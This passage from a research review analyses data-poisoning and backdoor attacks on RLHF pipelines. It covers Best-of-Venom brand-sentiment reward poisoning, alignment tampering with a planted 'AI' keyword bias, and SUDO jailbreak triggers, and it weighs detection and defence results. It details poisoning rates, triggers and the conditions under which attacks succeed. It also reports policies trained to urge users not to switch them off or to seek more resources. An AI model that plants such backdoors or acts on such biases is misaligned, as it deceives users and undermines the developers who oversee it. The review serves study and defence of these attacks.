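Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a reward model that favours mentions of a target in one tone and penalises mentions in the other. To see what the contrast pairs contributed, they trained reward models without them, using only pairs in which a rewritten answer with the right tone beat a rejected one. These models learned to reward mentions of the target largely regardless of tone. On HH-RLHF, the models scored the rewritten answer above the annotators' preferred answer in 99.6% of test pairs, but when both answers mentioned the target, they scored the one with the right tone higher only 61.5% of the time. When a good answer without the target was paired with one that mentioned it in the wrong tone, the models scored the good answer higher in only 0.6% of pairs.

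The results on SHP were similar, at 98.1%, 55.9% and 2.0%. No training example had rewarded the wrong tone. But a mention in any tone was enough to separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones, so training did not push the reward model to learn anything narrower.

With the contrast pairs included, the reward models chose the right tone in roughly 92% of pairs on both datasets, but this took a fair number of contrast pairs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues halved the poisoned data for HH-RLHF, including the contrast pairs, the figure fell to 57.5%. For negative sentiment it was 34.7%, so those reward models usually preferred praise when the attacker wanted criticism. Even with the full set, the reward model for positive mentions of Coca Cola on SHP ranked a hostile mention above a good clean answer in 77% of pairs.

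Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on contrast in supervised fine-tuning, this time in the prompt. In *Homeopathic Learning*, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking copy of it had written for a user called Michael. The model never answered in German afterwards. When they added 100,000 lists that an unmodified copy had written for other users, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. In the regression model they use to explain this, the task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can attribute the German to the name only when other examples contain the task without the name. The *Best-of-Venom* reward models likewise learned to distinguish the two tones only when their data contained both, but that data did not contrast prompts where a mention was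 welcome with prompts where it was not.

### Pepsi for Coca Cola

The contrast pairs don't show whether the reward model had learned to favour the name itself or the kind of passage in which the name tends to appear. To test this, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target in the test answers with something similar: Coca Cola with Pepsi, Shell with BP, Pfizer with Merck, refugees with migrants, Planned Parenthood with family planning clinics, and Antifa with the Colombian guerrilla group FARC. If only the surrounding passage mattered, the reward models would have preferred the altered answers at the same rate as before.

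| Dataset and sentiment | Prefers the answer with the target | Prefers the answer with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, positive | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF, negative | 80.4% | 51.3% |
| SHP, positive | 91.2% | 74.9% |
| SHP, negative | 88.5% | 75.9% |

On average the preference fell by 24.0 points on HH-RLHF, to 63.8%, and by 14.4 points on SHP, to 75.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that the reward models are sensitive to the entity, as the attacker wanted, and the drop supports that. But the models still preferred the answers naming substitutes such as Pepsi or BP in most pairs, even though annotators had preferred the competing answer and nobody had poisoned the data in their favour. Part of the reward for the target seems to have carried over to its substitutes.

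The effect carried over to some substitutes more than others. On HH-RLHF with positive sentiment, replacing refugees with migrants made little difference (95.4% to 91.4%), while replacing Antifa with FARC removed most of the effect (94.0% to 55.7%). Replacing Coca Cola with Pepsi fell in between (97.0% to 86.4%). The reward models seem to generalise to words with similar meanings, much as the summarising models in the previous section responded to near-synonyms of their trigger. The test covered only the reward model, so we don't know whether any of the policies also began to recommend Pepsi.

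Answer length explains some of the preference on HH-RLHF, where replies are short and adding a remark about Shell makes them longer. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the reward model's intended choice in 78.5% of the positive-sentiment pairs and 75.0% of the negative ones. The poisoned reward models did much better with positive sentiment (95.2%) but only slightly better with negative sentiment (80.4%), so a preference for longer answers could account for much of what they learned in the negative runs. On SHP, picking the longer answer is right only 57% of the time, so length can't explain the result.

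### From a few per cent to all of them

Best-of-N training can quickly amplify a rare behaviour. If 3% of a policy's answers mention Coca Cola, and each answer is an independent draw, a batch of 32 has a $1 - 0.97^{32}$, or about 62%, chance of containing at least one mention. If the reward model always ranked an answer with a mention first, about 62% of the new training examples would mention Coca Cola. One more round would bring the share close to 100%.

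The increase was slower in real runs. On HH-RLHF, the share of answers that mentioned refugees favourably rose over three rounds from 3.1% to 20.2%, then 78.6%, then 99.7%. Mentions presumably cluster on some prompts and are absent from others, and the reward model doesn't always rank them first, which would slow the increase.

In Baumgärtner and colleagues' 24 runs, the attack succeeded only when the reward model scored the rewritten answer above the annotators' preferred one in at least 82.8% of test pairs. It succeeded in every run where more than 5.3% of the initial policy's samples mentioned the target in the intended tone.

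Neither figure cleanly separates the successful attacks from the failures. The attack for negative mentions of Coca Cola on HH-RLHF narrowly succeeded with a reward model that preferred the rewritten answers only 71.4% of the time, which Baumgärtner and colleagues note as an exception. Three attacks on SHP failed with reward models well above 82.8%. In one of them, for positive mentions of Coca Cola, the reward model preferred the rewritten answers 94.0% of the time, but the policy's mentions rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%. A strongly biased reward model was therefore nearly always necessary, but it did not guarantee success. The 5.3% is the highest starting rate among the failures, for negative mentions of Shell on SHP. Every run that started above it succeeded, as did six of the twelve that started at or below it.

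Baumgärtner and colleagues suspect that, in the runs that stalled, the policy's own mentions of the target looked too different from the rewritten answers for the reward model to detect them. In two of these runs, negative refugees on HH-RLHF and negative Shell on SHP, the reward model ranked answers containing the target barely higher than other answers.

DPO has no such loop, because it doesn't sample new answers from the model during training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% poisoned pairs, each favouring an answer with a negative stance towards AI. Both models tested learned to prefer the poisoned answer in nearly all of those training pairs, but the preference carried over only partially to their answers to new prompts. DPO may not be the only reason for this partial transfer, since the stance was negative rather than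 favourable.

### Criticism spread less than praise

On HH-RLHF, the final share of answers that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment averaged 99.8% when that sentiment was positive and 32.8% when it was negative. On SHP, the averages were 71.5% and 13.5%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that it is generally harder to make a model criticise a target than praise it, but they don't explain why.

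The starting rates account for part of the gap. After supervised fine-tuning, favourable mentions on HH-RLHF averaged 9.6% and unfavourable ones 1.3%, so best-of-N had far fewer critical answers to select. On SHP the averages were 19.3% and 6.3%. The reward models also learned the negative preference less well, though mainly on HH-RLHF. That dataset rewards harmlessness, and annotators who mark down hostile answers would counteract an attack that promotes them. On SHP, the two kinds of reward model were almost equally strong, so the starting rates probably matter more there.

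The policy also seems to have learned to mention the name more readily than to criticise it. In the negative run for Planned Parenthood on HH-RLHF, 99.8% of final answers mentioned the organisation but only 75.2% did so negatively. One policy meant to disparage Shell recommended a Shell stain remover for furniture and warned against using Shell products in the same answer. In *PoisonBench* (2024), where the attacker's pairs tied the entity to a trigger, mentions were mostly positive or neutral.

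### Ranking the same answers with a clean reward model

The poisoned reward model picks the answers, so the final percentages alone don't show how much the policy itself changed. To measure that change, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rerank the poisoned policy's answers from each stage. They only looked at which answers ranked first and did not use them for further training.

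After supervised fine-tuning and after the first round, the clean reward model rarely selected an answer that mentioned the target, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model favoured them. The clean model began to select them only once most of the policy's answers mentioned the target. By then it could do so without favouring the target, because if 90% of the answers to a prompt mention Pfizer, a reward model whose scores are unaffected by mentions of Pfizer will still select one of them about nine times in ten. At that stage the preference is in the policy's weights, so replacing the reward model would not remove it.

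This is good evidence that the mentions depended on the reward, at least early on, and that the policy later produced them without it. It also leads Baumgärtner and colleagues to suggest, as a defence, taking the data for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to reach both.

That defence works only if the mentions don't make an answer better. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran experiments that included a model promoting Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike through its own biased answers. They trained a policy whose biased answers were also its most helpful ones. Even unbiased reward models then selected more biased answers as the number of samples grew.

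## A keyword habit that spread from some prompts to all

The attacks on answer length and brand mentions needed someone to flip labels or add doctored pairs. In experiments on what they call alignment tampering, Hahm and colleagues left the labels unaltered and prepared the policy instead. Developers often build preference data from the policy's own answers. If the policy's better answers also carry a bias, raters who care only about quality can choose the biased answers, and the data won't show that they chose them for their quality.

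In the main experiment, the bias was the word "AI" and the trigger was the phrase "can you". Before reinforcement learning, the policy mentioned AI in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the trigger and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts. By the end of training, it mentioned AI in practically every answer, with or without the trigger.

### A policy with two kinds of answer

Hahm and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on answers to prompts from HH-RLHF, the set of assistant conversations that *Best-of-Venom* also used. The answers came in three groups of 5,120. In the first group, the prompts contained the trigger "can you", and the answers were accurate, safe and full of the keyword "AI". In the second, the prompts also contained the trigger, but the answers were unhelpful and harmful and didn't use the keyword. In the third, the prompts lacked the trigger,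 and the answers were of the same kind as in the second.

The good answers in the policy's training therefore all contained the keyword. The policy learned to give both good and bad answers to "can you" prompts, and it was supposed to give only bad answers to other prompts.

GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, then acted as the judge, ranking four of the policy's answers to each prompt on ordinary criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. These rankings supplied the preference pairs. In 41.21% of the pairs, the winner mentioned AI and the loser did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. In the rest, either both answers mentioned AI or neither did.

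People ranked the answers in much the same way. Twenty paid participants picked the best and worst of four answers for each of 993 usable prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer had the keyword and the worst did not, while the reverse was true in 1.31%. Everyone involved was honest and careful, and the raters' choices were correct by the criteria they had been given.

### The preference data had already leaked

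Most of the lopsided pairs must have come from prompts without the trigger, because only 20.06% of HH-RLHF prompts contain "can you". Even if every one of those prompts had produced a pair in which only the winner mentioned AI, they would account for 20 of the 41 percentage points. This assumes that the prompts were a representative sample of the dataset, with the same number of pairs for each. That seems likely, since Hahm and colleagues cite the phrase's natural frequency to explain why the attack carries over to other datasets.

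In three further datasets the trigger was rarer, and the same arithmetic gives a more extreme result:

| Source of the prompts | Prompts containing "can you" | Only the winner mentions AI | Only the loser does | Minimum share of winner-only pairs from prompts without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 20.06% | 41.21% | 0.12% | 51% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 11.58% | 37.75% | 1.28% | 69% |
| HelpSteer | 5.72% | 30.45% | 0.04% | 81% |
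| UltraFeedback | 4.08% | 30.33% | 0.22% | 87% |

A keyword rate of 11.8% is enough to do this because the judge saw four answers at a time. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of the four mentions AI is $1 - 0.882^4$, or about 39%. When the answers that mention AI are also the good ones, the judge prefers them.

The 11.8% evidently included some of the prepared policy's good, keyword-filled answers, given to prompts without "can you", as well as any ordinary mentions of AI. In the policy's pairs, answers with the keyword almost never lost to answers without it, on any kind of prompt. By contrast, ordinary mentions of AI don't make an answer better. Two small models that Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary chat data used the word in 10% to 18% of their answers, but it was slightly rarer when an outside reward model picked the best of 16 answers than when it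 picked the best of four.

The habit had therefore begun to spread to prompts without the trigger during supervised fine-tuning, before the model received any reward. The trigger still made a large difference at that stage, but reinforcement learning then removed that difference.

### A general liking for the keyword

Hahm and colleagues tested the reward model trained on these pairs with 1,000 new prompts from HH-RLHF. They had a language model write two answers to each prompt, as similar as possible except that one kept mentioning AI. The reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs. Answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without it.

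The description of these prompts doesn't restrict them to ones with the trigger, so about a fifth of them should contain it. If the reward model had preferred the keyword only after "can you", the total would have been at most 60%, with the keyword chosen every time on those prompts and half the time on the others. To reach 76.9%, the model must have preferred the keyword in at least 71% of the pairs without the trigger.

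This case differs most from the "How" experiment in what the reward model learned. In that experiment, the reward model's rankings looked conditional, but the policy's behaviour did not. Here the reward model had learned a fairly general preference for mentions of AI, and little in its training data favoured a narrower one. On prompts without the trigger, the response containing the keyword was preferred in plenty of pairs and rejected in hardly any. The general preference fitted the pairs in which that response was preferred, and limiting it to text after "can you" would have made the fit worse.

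### From a fifth of answers to all of them

Hahm and colleagues measured the trained policies on 500 ordinary prompts. Under both PPO and DPO, the share of answers containing the keyword rose from 0.194 to about 1.00. Under best-of-N, which doesn't change the policy's weights, the share rose from 0.20 with a single answer to 0.60 with the best of 16.

These are rates for all the prompts together, but they are informative about each group. If a share $s$ of the prompts contains the trigger, then

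$$\text{overall rate} = s \times \text{rate with trigger} + (1-s) \times \text{rate without}$$

With $s$ at 0.20 and the starting rates of 0.424 and 0.118, the formula gives 0.18, close to the measured 0.194. If training had affected only prompts with the trigger, it could at most have raised the first rate to 1, for an overall rate of about 0.3. An overall rate near 1.00 is possible only if both groups are near 1.00. Users would then get the keyword equally often whether or not they wrote the trigger phrase "can you", so the trigger would no longer make a difference.

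In the best-of-16 result, the keyword could still have been more common in answers to "can you" prompts than in other answers. But even if every answer to a "can you" prompt contained it, about half of the other answers must have contained it too for the overall rate to reach 0.60.

A spillover ratio is hard to compute here because no policy went through the same process without the planted link. Measured from the starting policy, the keyword rate rose by about 88 percentage points without the trigger and 58 with it, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is above 1 mostly because the rate on "can you" prompts had less room to rise. It is more sensible to treat it as 1, meaning that the change no longer depends on the trigger.

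The KL penalty barely restrained the policy. Hahm and colleagues set its strength, $\beta$, to 0.001 in the PPO runs. At that strength, a reward advantage of only 0.01 would multiply the odds of a keyword answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, under the exact solution of the training objective. PPO doesn't reach the exact solution, but a stronger penalty might well have kept the keyword rate below 100%. It would also have slowed the improvement in the answers, which went from harmful to helpful and safe as the keyword spread. A developer who tracked only answer quality would have concluded that training was going well.

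### Reward models that disliked the keyword

An obvious precaution is to use a reward model that never saw the policy's answers. Hahm and colleagues tried four public ones with high benchmark scores: Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. In the matched-pair test, all four scored the answer with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time. Yet when the same models were used to pick the best of several answers from the prepared policy, the keyword rate still rose.

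A reward model can favour answers that contain a keyword even when the keyword itself lowers their score. On matched answers, Skywork-Reward scored the version with the keyword "AI" about 4.5 points lower on average. But among the prepared policy's answers, it scored those with "AI" about 31 points higher, because the answers without it were so bad. It would have chosen a good answer without "AI" if the policy had produced one.

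The general rule is a theorem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, were interested in models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but their result applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's answers to a given prompt that have the trait. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those answers and $m_0$ the average over the rest. At the exact solution of the training objective, the trait's share changes by

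$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The sign depends only on whether $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, meaning that answers with the trait tend to get more reward, for whatever reason. This can happen even if the reward model ignores the trait itself or penalizes it. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where the effect depends on how highly answers with the trait rank among the policy's own answers.

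If the policy had never used the keyword on prompts without "can you", the factor $p(1-p)$ would have been zero there and the formula would predict no change. But $p$ was about 0.12, and the keyword came with the better answers on those prompts too. The theorem treats each prompt separately, while PPO updates one network for all prompts, so what the policy learned on "can you" prompts may also have added to the spread.

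### Taking the experiment apart

The reward model may score the keyword highly, or the policy may be able to produce good responses only with the keyword. Several further runs help to separate these two causes.

Hahm and colleagues varied the link between keyword and quality. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than those that didn't, the keyword rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of samples grew from 1 to 16. In that version, the keyword appeared only in the winner in 22.56% of preference pairs and only in the loser in 0.66%. When the answers were about equal in quality, the keyword appeared slightly more often in the loser (9.21% against 5.74%), and the rate did not rise. They conclude that the link to quality is necessary for amplification.

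However, a biased reward model can raise keyword use even in a policy without the planted link. The two small models fine-tuned on ordinary chat data did not have this link, but both used the keyword more after PPO with reward models trained on the prepared policy's biased pairs. At the checkpoint with the best answers, Qwen3-4B used the keyword 21.4% of the time, up from 10.0% before training, and Llama-3.2-3B used it 15.0% of the time, up from 11.0%. Both increases were far smaller than the prepared policy's.

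These are smaller models stopped at a chosen checkpoint, so the comparison is rough, but I think most of the jump to 1.00 happened because the policy itself tended to put the keyword in its better answers. The reward scores also support this. On matched pairs, the keyword alone raised the original reward model's score by about 0.6 points. Among the prepared policy's own answers, those with the keyword scored about 8.5 points higher than those without it, so most of that gap must be a reward for quality.

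When Hahm and colleagues left out the third group of training answers, the bad ones to prompts without the trigger phrase "can you", the policy used the keyword at nearly the same rate with the trigger (50.9%) and without it (48.3%). Best-of-16 then raised the overall rate from 45.4% to 97.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that the mechanism differs from a standard backdoor.

In the main experiment, the third group of answers had cut the keyword rate on prompts without the trigger from about 48% to 12%. These answers supplied the kind of contrast that had kept the German answers tied to one name in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. But a 12% rate was still enough for PPO and DPO to undo the separation between prompts with and without the trigger.

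In another run, only 3% or 5% of the preference data were biased pairs, and the rest were ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. At 5%, best-of-N raised the keyword rate about as much as it did with the full biased set. The "How" attack had the same poisoning rate, but the labels here were accurate. The effect also appeared outside Qwen models. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as the starting model, the best of 16 answers had the keyword 78.2% of the time, up from 24.4% for a single answer.

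### Nine other biases

The word "AI" is harmless, and Hahm and colleagues chose it because it is easy to count. They repeated the experiment with nine less benign biases. Three were propaganda for militarism, populism and a form of sexism that declares women superior to men. Three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The last three were goals that might help an AI system in almost any task. A policy biased towards self-preservation stressed how much users would lose by switching it off, one biased towards resource acquisition asked for more data or resources, and one biased towards "cognitive enhancement" asked users for feedback or for their own approach to the problem.

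Reinforcement learning amplified all nine biases. The preference data were similar for each bias, which appeared only in the winning response in 32% (self-preservation) to 43% (resource acquisition) of pairs, and only in the losing response in at most 1.5%.

The judge probably did mark down answers that praised war in reply to everyday requests, but the alternative was an answer that told the user to do something harmful. The planted gap in quality in these experiments is much wider than one would expect between two answers from a commercial model. The equal-quality and slightly-better runs are therefore the more realistic guide to what a subtler attack could achieve, but Hahm and colleagues tried those only with the keyword. They also leave open whether such a link ever arises in ordinary training without someone planting it.

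### Repairs that cost quality

Hahm and colleagues tested three reward model designs meant to resist superficial features of this kind. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation to keep little beyond what predicts the preference. WARM averages the weights of several reward models. RRM adds artificial pairs to the training data. The table shows how each did under PPO. The win rate is how often a GPT-4.1 judge preferred the trained policy's answer in a pairwise comparison.

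| Reward model | Prefers "AI" in matched pairs | Keyword rate under PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | rises to 1.0 | above 0.9 |
| RRM | 62.6% | at most 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | at most 0.59 | 0.64 |

RRM and InfoRM kept the keyword rate low, but the answers also improved much less. InfoRM's reward model favoured the keyword more than the ordinary one did (87.0% against 76.9%) and still produced the lowest keyword rate, which suggests that the policy learned less overall. The best-of-N results support this explanation. Best-of-N doesn't train the policy, so slow learning can't keep the keyword rate down, and the rate rose with quality almost identically for all three reward models.

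RRM's failure is the most instructive because the method was designed with this problem in mind. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) proves that ordinary reward-model training can't always tell whether people prefer an answer for its quality or for a superficial feature. In the paper's example, the two are perfectly correlated, so a reward model that scores only the feature fits the data as well as one that scores only quality. The remedy is to add pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, along with ties between two off-topic answers. A feature that doesn't depend on the prompt should then appear in losing answers about as often as in winning ones.

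The added pairs dilute the imbalance but don't remove the original pairs. In the data that Hahm and colleagues used to train RRM, the keyword appeared only in the winner in 10.32% of pairs and only in the loser in 4.11%, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, down from more than 300 to 1 before the additions. The method partly worked, since RRM was the only one of the three whose preference for the keyword in matched pairs fell below the ordinary reward model's. But even a reward model with no preference for the keyword wouldn't have been enough, as the results from the four outside models had already shown.

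Retraining the reward model on fresh answers eventually worked better. Hahm and colleagues took the best policy from each round, had it answer 2,560 new prompts, added the judge's rankings to the preference data, trained a new reward model and started again from the original policy. The keyword spread as fast as before in the second and third rounds, but more slowly in the fourth, and it was largely suppressed in the fifth. Retraining suppressed the keyword because the policy that wrote the added answers used it nearly everywhere, so the winning and losing answers both contained it and the pair gave the reward model no evidence about it. Such pairs grew from 3.12% of the data to 64.52%, while pairs with the keyword only in the winner fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. However, the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

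They also tried to detect the prepared policy before reinforcement learning. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and checked whether high-reward and low-reward answers formed separate clusters. The test flagged 50 prompts, compared with two for a model fine-tuned on ordinary data. "Can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, but 56% of them didn't contain the trigger. After PPO, nearly every answer has the keyword, so there would presumably be no second cluster to find.

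The prepared policy lacked any example of a good answer without the keyword, and a newer method could supply some. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a winning answer, change a superficial feature while keeping the substance, and add both versions to the preference data as equals, with the winner picked at random. They point out that more data of the original kind wouldn't help, because the false signal comes from how the data are produced. To save computation, they keep only the ties on which the trained model's scores for the two versions differ most.

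In DPO, such ties would work directly against the policy's preference for "AI". But Moya and colleagues were not trying to stop alignment tampering. Their way of making ties requires knowing which feature to change, and a developer who already knew that the keyword was "AI" could just delete it.

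## Jailbreak triggers that stayed conditional or disappeared

In the keyword experiment, the trigger "can you" no longer made any difference by the end of training. "SUDO", which Rando and Tramèr attached to harmful requests, still made a difference when at least 5% of the data was poisoned. The policy then gave harmful answers when the trigger was present and refused when it was absent. With up to 4% poisoned, it refused in both cases. The backdoor at 5% and above may be less clean than it appears, because the refusals themselves also changed in a way that the main measurement could not detect.

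### A reversed reward model and an unaffected policy

Rando and Tramèr used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 42,537 harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF. They poisoned existing pairs by adding the trigger and swapping the winning and losing answers. The table gives the share of test pairs in which each reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, without trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, without trigger | 13B, with trigger |
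|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning never lowered the 7B reward model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger. A reward model that is normally right 74% of the time would be right 26% of the time if it reversed every ranking. On triggered prompts, the 7B model's accuracy fell about two thirds of the way to 26% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and nine tenths of the way at 4%. But policies of both sizes were unaffected until the rate reached 5%, and the backdoor was stronger at 10%.

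This is partly because the reward model favoured harmful answers to triggered prompts by wider margins as the poisoning rate rose. A higher rate also puts more triggered prompts into PPO. A run with two passes over the data at 3% slightly separates these effects. The trigger appeared about 2,550 times in that run, compared with about 2,130 times in a single pass at 5%. The backdoor appeared but was weaker than at 5%, so the number of times the trigger appeared can't be the whole explanation.

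Concentrating the poison on one topic also helped the attack. When Rando and Tramèr altered only conversations about murder, a 3% poisoning rate was enough to make the policy comply with triggered requests on that subject. The effect carried over only weakly to other kinds of harm, so the behaviour depended on the topic as well as the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr also trained models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoor did not work on new prompts and topics, and they conclude that PPO makes it generalise. If so, PPO spread harmful compliance from one triggered topic to another, but not to prompts without the trigger.

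### What the average reward left out

To test the policies, Rando and Tramèr took 224 prompts from the test set, generated an answer to each with and without "SUDO", and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the trigger before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers. They report that the average score on prompts without the trigger stayed steady as the poisoning rate rose.

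Their appendix shows answers to eight randomly chosen prompts, all meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Without the trigger, the 7B policy poisoned at 10% replied to all eight with only "...". The 13B policy did the same for seven. No policy trained at a lower poisoning rate gave that reply to any of the eight.

The average score can't show this change because the clean reward model had learned only to prefer harmless answers, and an answer of three dots is harmless. A policy could replace every refusal with dots and keep roughly the same score.

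Like the heavily poisoned policies, the clean baselines had mostly stopped engaging with harmful requests. The 7B baseline answered six of the eight prompts with "Sorry, what?", and the 13B baseline gave that reply three times and an empty answer twice. A user would therefore lose little from the poisoning, though a tester comparing a clean and a poisoned model could immediately tell them apart because their non-answers differ.

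It is also unclear whether the poison caused the change. Several of the other policies had stock phrases too. The 7B policy nearly always replied "Please don't do this" at 4%, and usually "That is not true" at 5%. These phrases follow no obvious progression and may just reflect where each run happened to settle. The fact that both sizes ended up replying "..." may not be independent confirmation, because both policies trained against 7B reward models poisoned at the same rate, quite possibly the same one. If that reward model happened to score dots highly, both policies could have learned to produce them for that reason.

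Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "a brittle process" and say that their pipeline can easily produce badly formatted or useless text. They tuned settings such as the KL penalty and added degenerate answers to the reward model's training data as losing answers. They describe the remaining failures as occasional, but in the random sample from the 10% policies, 15 of 16 answers without the trigger were only dots.

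The policies trained at 10% poisoning were also terse when the trigger was present. The 13B policy answered four of the eight triggered prompts with "Sure thing!" and gave no instructions. The 7B policy trained at 5% often answered triggered prompts with whole sentences or lists. A higher poisoning rate made the backdoor stronger as measured by the clean reward model, but didn't necessarily make the answers more useful to an attacker.

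### Five models with a quarter of the data poisoned

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) gives actual averages for later models from the same group. For a contest to find hidden triggers, the group trained five LLaMA-2 7B policies, each with a different trigger and 25% of its data poisoned. The 2024 paper reports the mean score from a clean reward model with nothing added to the prompt, with the model's own trigger, and with random strings in place of the trigger. The last column below divides the fall in score caused by random strings by the fall caused by the trigger.

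| Model | Nothing added | Random strings | Own trigger | Random fall as share of trigger fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | −0.50 | −12.09 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.38 | −6.12 | 2% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −5.62 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.80 | −5.11 | 30% |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.93 | −7.44 | 10% |

The triggers lowered the score enormously, but random strings lowered it too. Some of these policies may have learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, such as complying whenever a prompt ends in an odd string. The second model leaked least and had a trigger made of digits and punctuation, while the fourth leaked most and had the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice". Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and there is no clean policy for comparison, so it is unclear how much a random string would lower the score without poisoning.

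Without a trigger added, the scores range from 1.88 to 3.33, although the models differed mainly in their triggers. If training runs vary that much, an average could seem "preserved" despite a fair-sized shift. The contestants also noticed that when asked for something unsafe without the trigger, the first and fourth models often returned nearly the same refusal message, while the other three did not.

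In *BEEAR*, which develops a method for removing backdoors, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently tested the first and fifth of these models. On 120 harmful requests without the trigger, a GPT-4 judge rated none of either model's answers fully harmful. With the trigger, it rated 95.0% and 91.7% of their answers fully harmful. The spillover ratio for harmful compliance in this test is 0, even without a clean baseline, because a rate of zero can't be an increase.

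The same models scored poorly on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, with 2.96 and 3.92 out of 10. Zeng and colleagues suggest that existing attacks may damage a model's general performance, but these low scores could just as well come from training a policy only to be harmless. A clean policy that answers most prompts with "Sorry, what?" would probably also score poorly, but nobody tested one on MT-Bench.

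### Poison in the fine-tuning data as well

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned each training stage separately and tested newer models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their trigger was a sentence a user might write: "I need an honest answer, no games."

The model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Ninety of the refusal examples (2%) were poisoned by adding the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. After this stage, the model complied with more than 90% of triggered requests and almost none of the others. It was then trained with PPO, using the same harmlessness data as the "SUDO" experiments.

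The outcome after PPO depended on which stages contained poison:

| Fine-tuning data | Reward model and PPO data | Compliance with triggered requests after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of refusals poisoned | clean | near zero in all four models |
| clean | 5% poisoned | near zero |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | 5% poisoned | high in the larger models, near zero in Qwen3 1.7B |

Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even when 10% of the preference data was poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues infer that the combination works only on models above a certain capacity, but only one of their models was below the supposed threshold.

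In the first row, clean PPO removed a backdoor although its prompts did not contain the trigger. Training the policy to refuse ordinary harmful requests also made it refuse triggered ones. An attacker worries about spillover in the other direction, from triggered prompts to ordinary ones. Clean training doesn't always remove a backdoor, and Zeng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which safety training left backdoors in place. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) trained a backdoored agent with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. The backdoor survived because the agent could do what the attacker wanted and still complete the task, so the reward did not discourage the backdoor behaviour.

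Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean PPO only deactivates the backdoor from fine-tuning, and that a poisoned reward model reactivates it. The results in the table don't establish this, because the clean and poisoned PPO runs both started from a model that still had the backdoor. The poisoned reward may have preserved the behaviour rather than revived it. Their three-stage pipeline is a better test because it included a round of clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO. The clean DPO suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model then failed to bring it back.

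The two stages also had to use the same trigger. In a run with Llama-3 8B, 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned with one trigger and 3% of the preference data with another. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on the clean reward model's scores, and the preference-data trigger had almost none.

Sanderson and colleagues say that a stealthy attack should leave the whole distribution of reward scores on prompts without the trigger close to that of a clean baseline. This is a better standard than an average, which can hide a minority of very bad answers. However, they present the results after PPO as histograms, without giving a number for the distance from the baseline, and they mostly discuss the gap between triggered and untriggered answers. They give the compliance rate without the trigger only for the fine-tuning stage.

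Neither of their measures would have detected the dots in the "SUDO" experiments, because they count a nonsensical answer as non-compliant and a harmlessness reward model would not necessarily give it a low score. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that harmful compliance did not visibly spread to ordinary prompts.

### Whether a poisoned reward is enough

Rando and Tramèr report a working backdoor with 5% of the preference data poisoned, while Sanderson and colleagues found almost no effect at the same rate unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. Much of this apparent conflict disappears because Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, which they mention in a footnote they did "out of simplicity". Their successful runs therefore had poison in both stages, the combination that also worked for Sanderson and colleagues in 2026.

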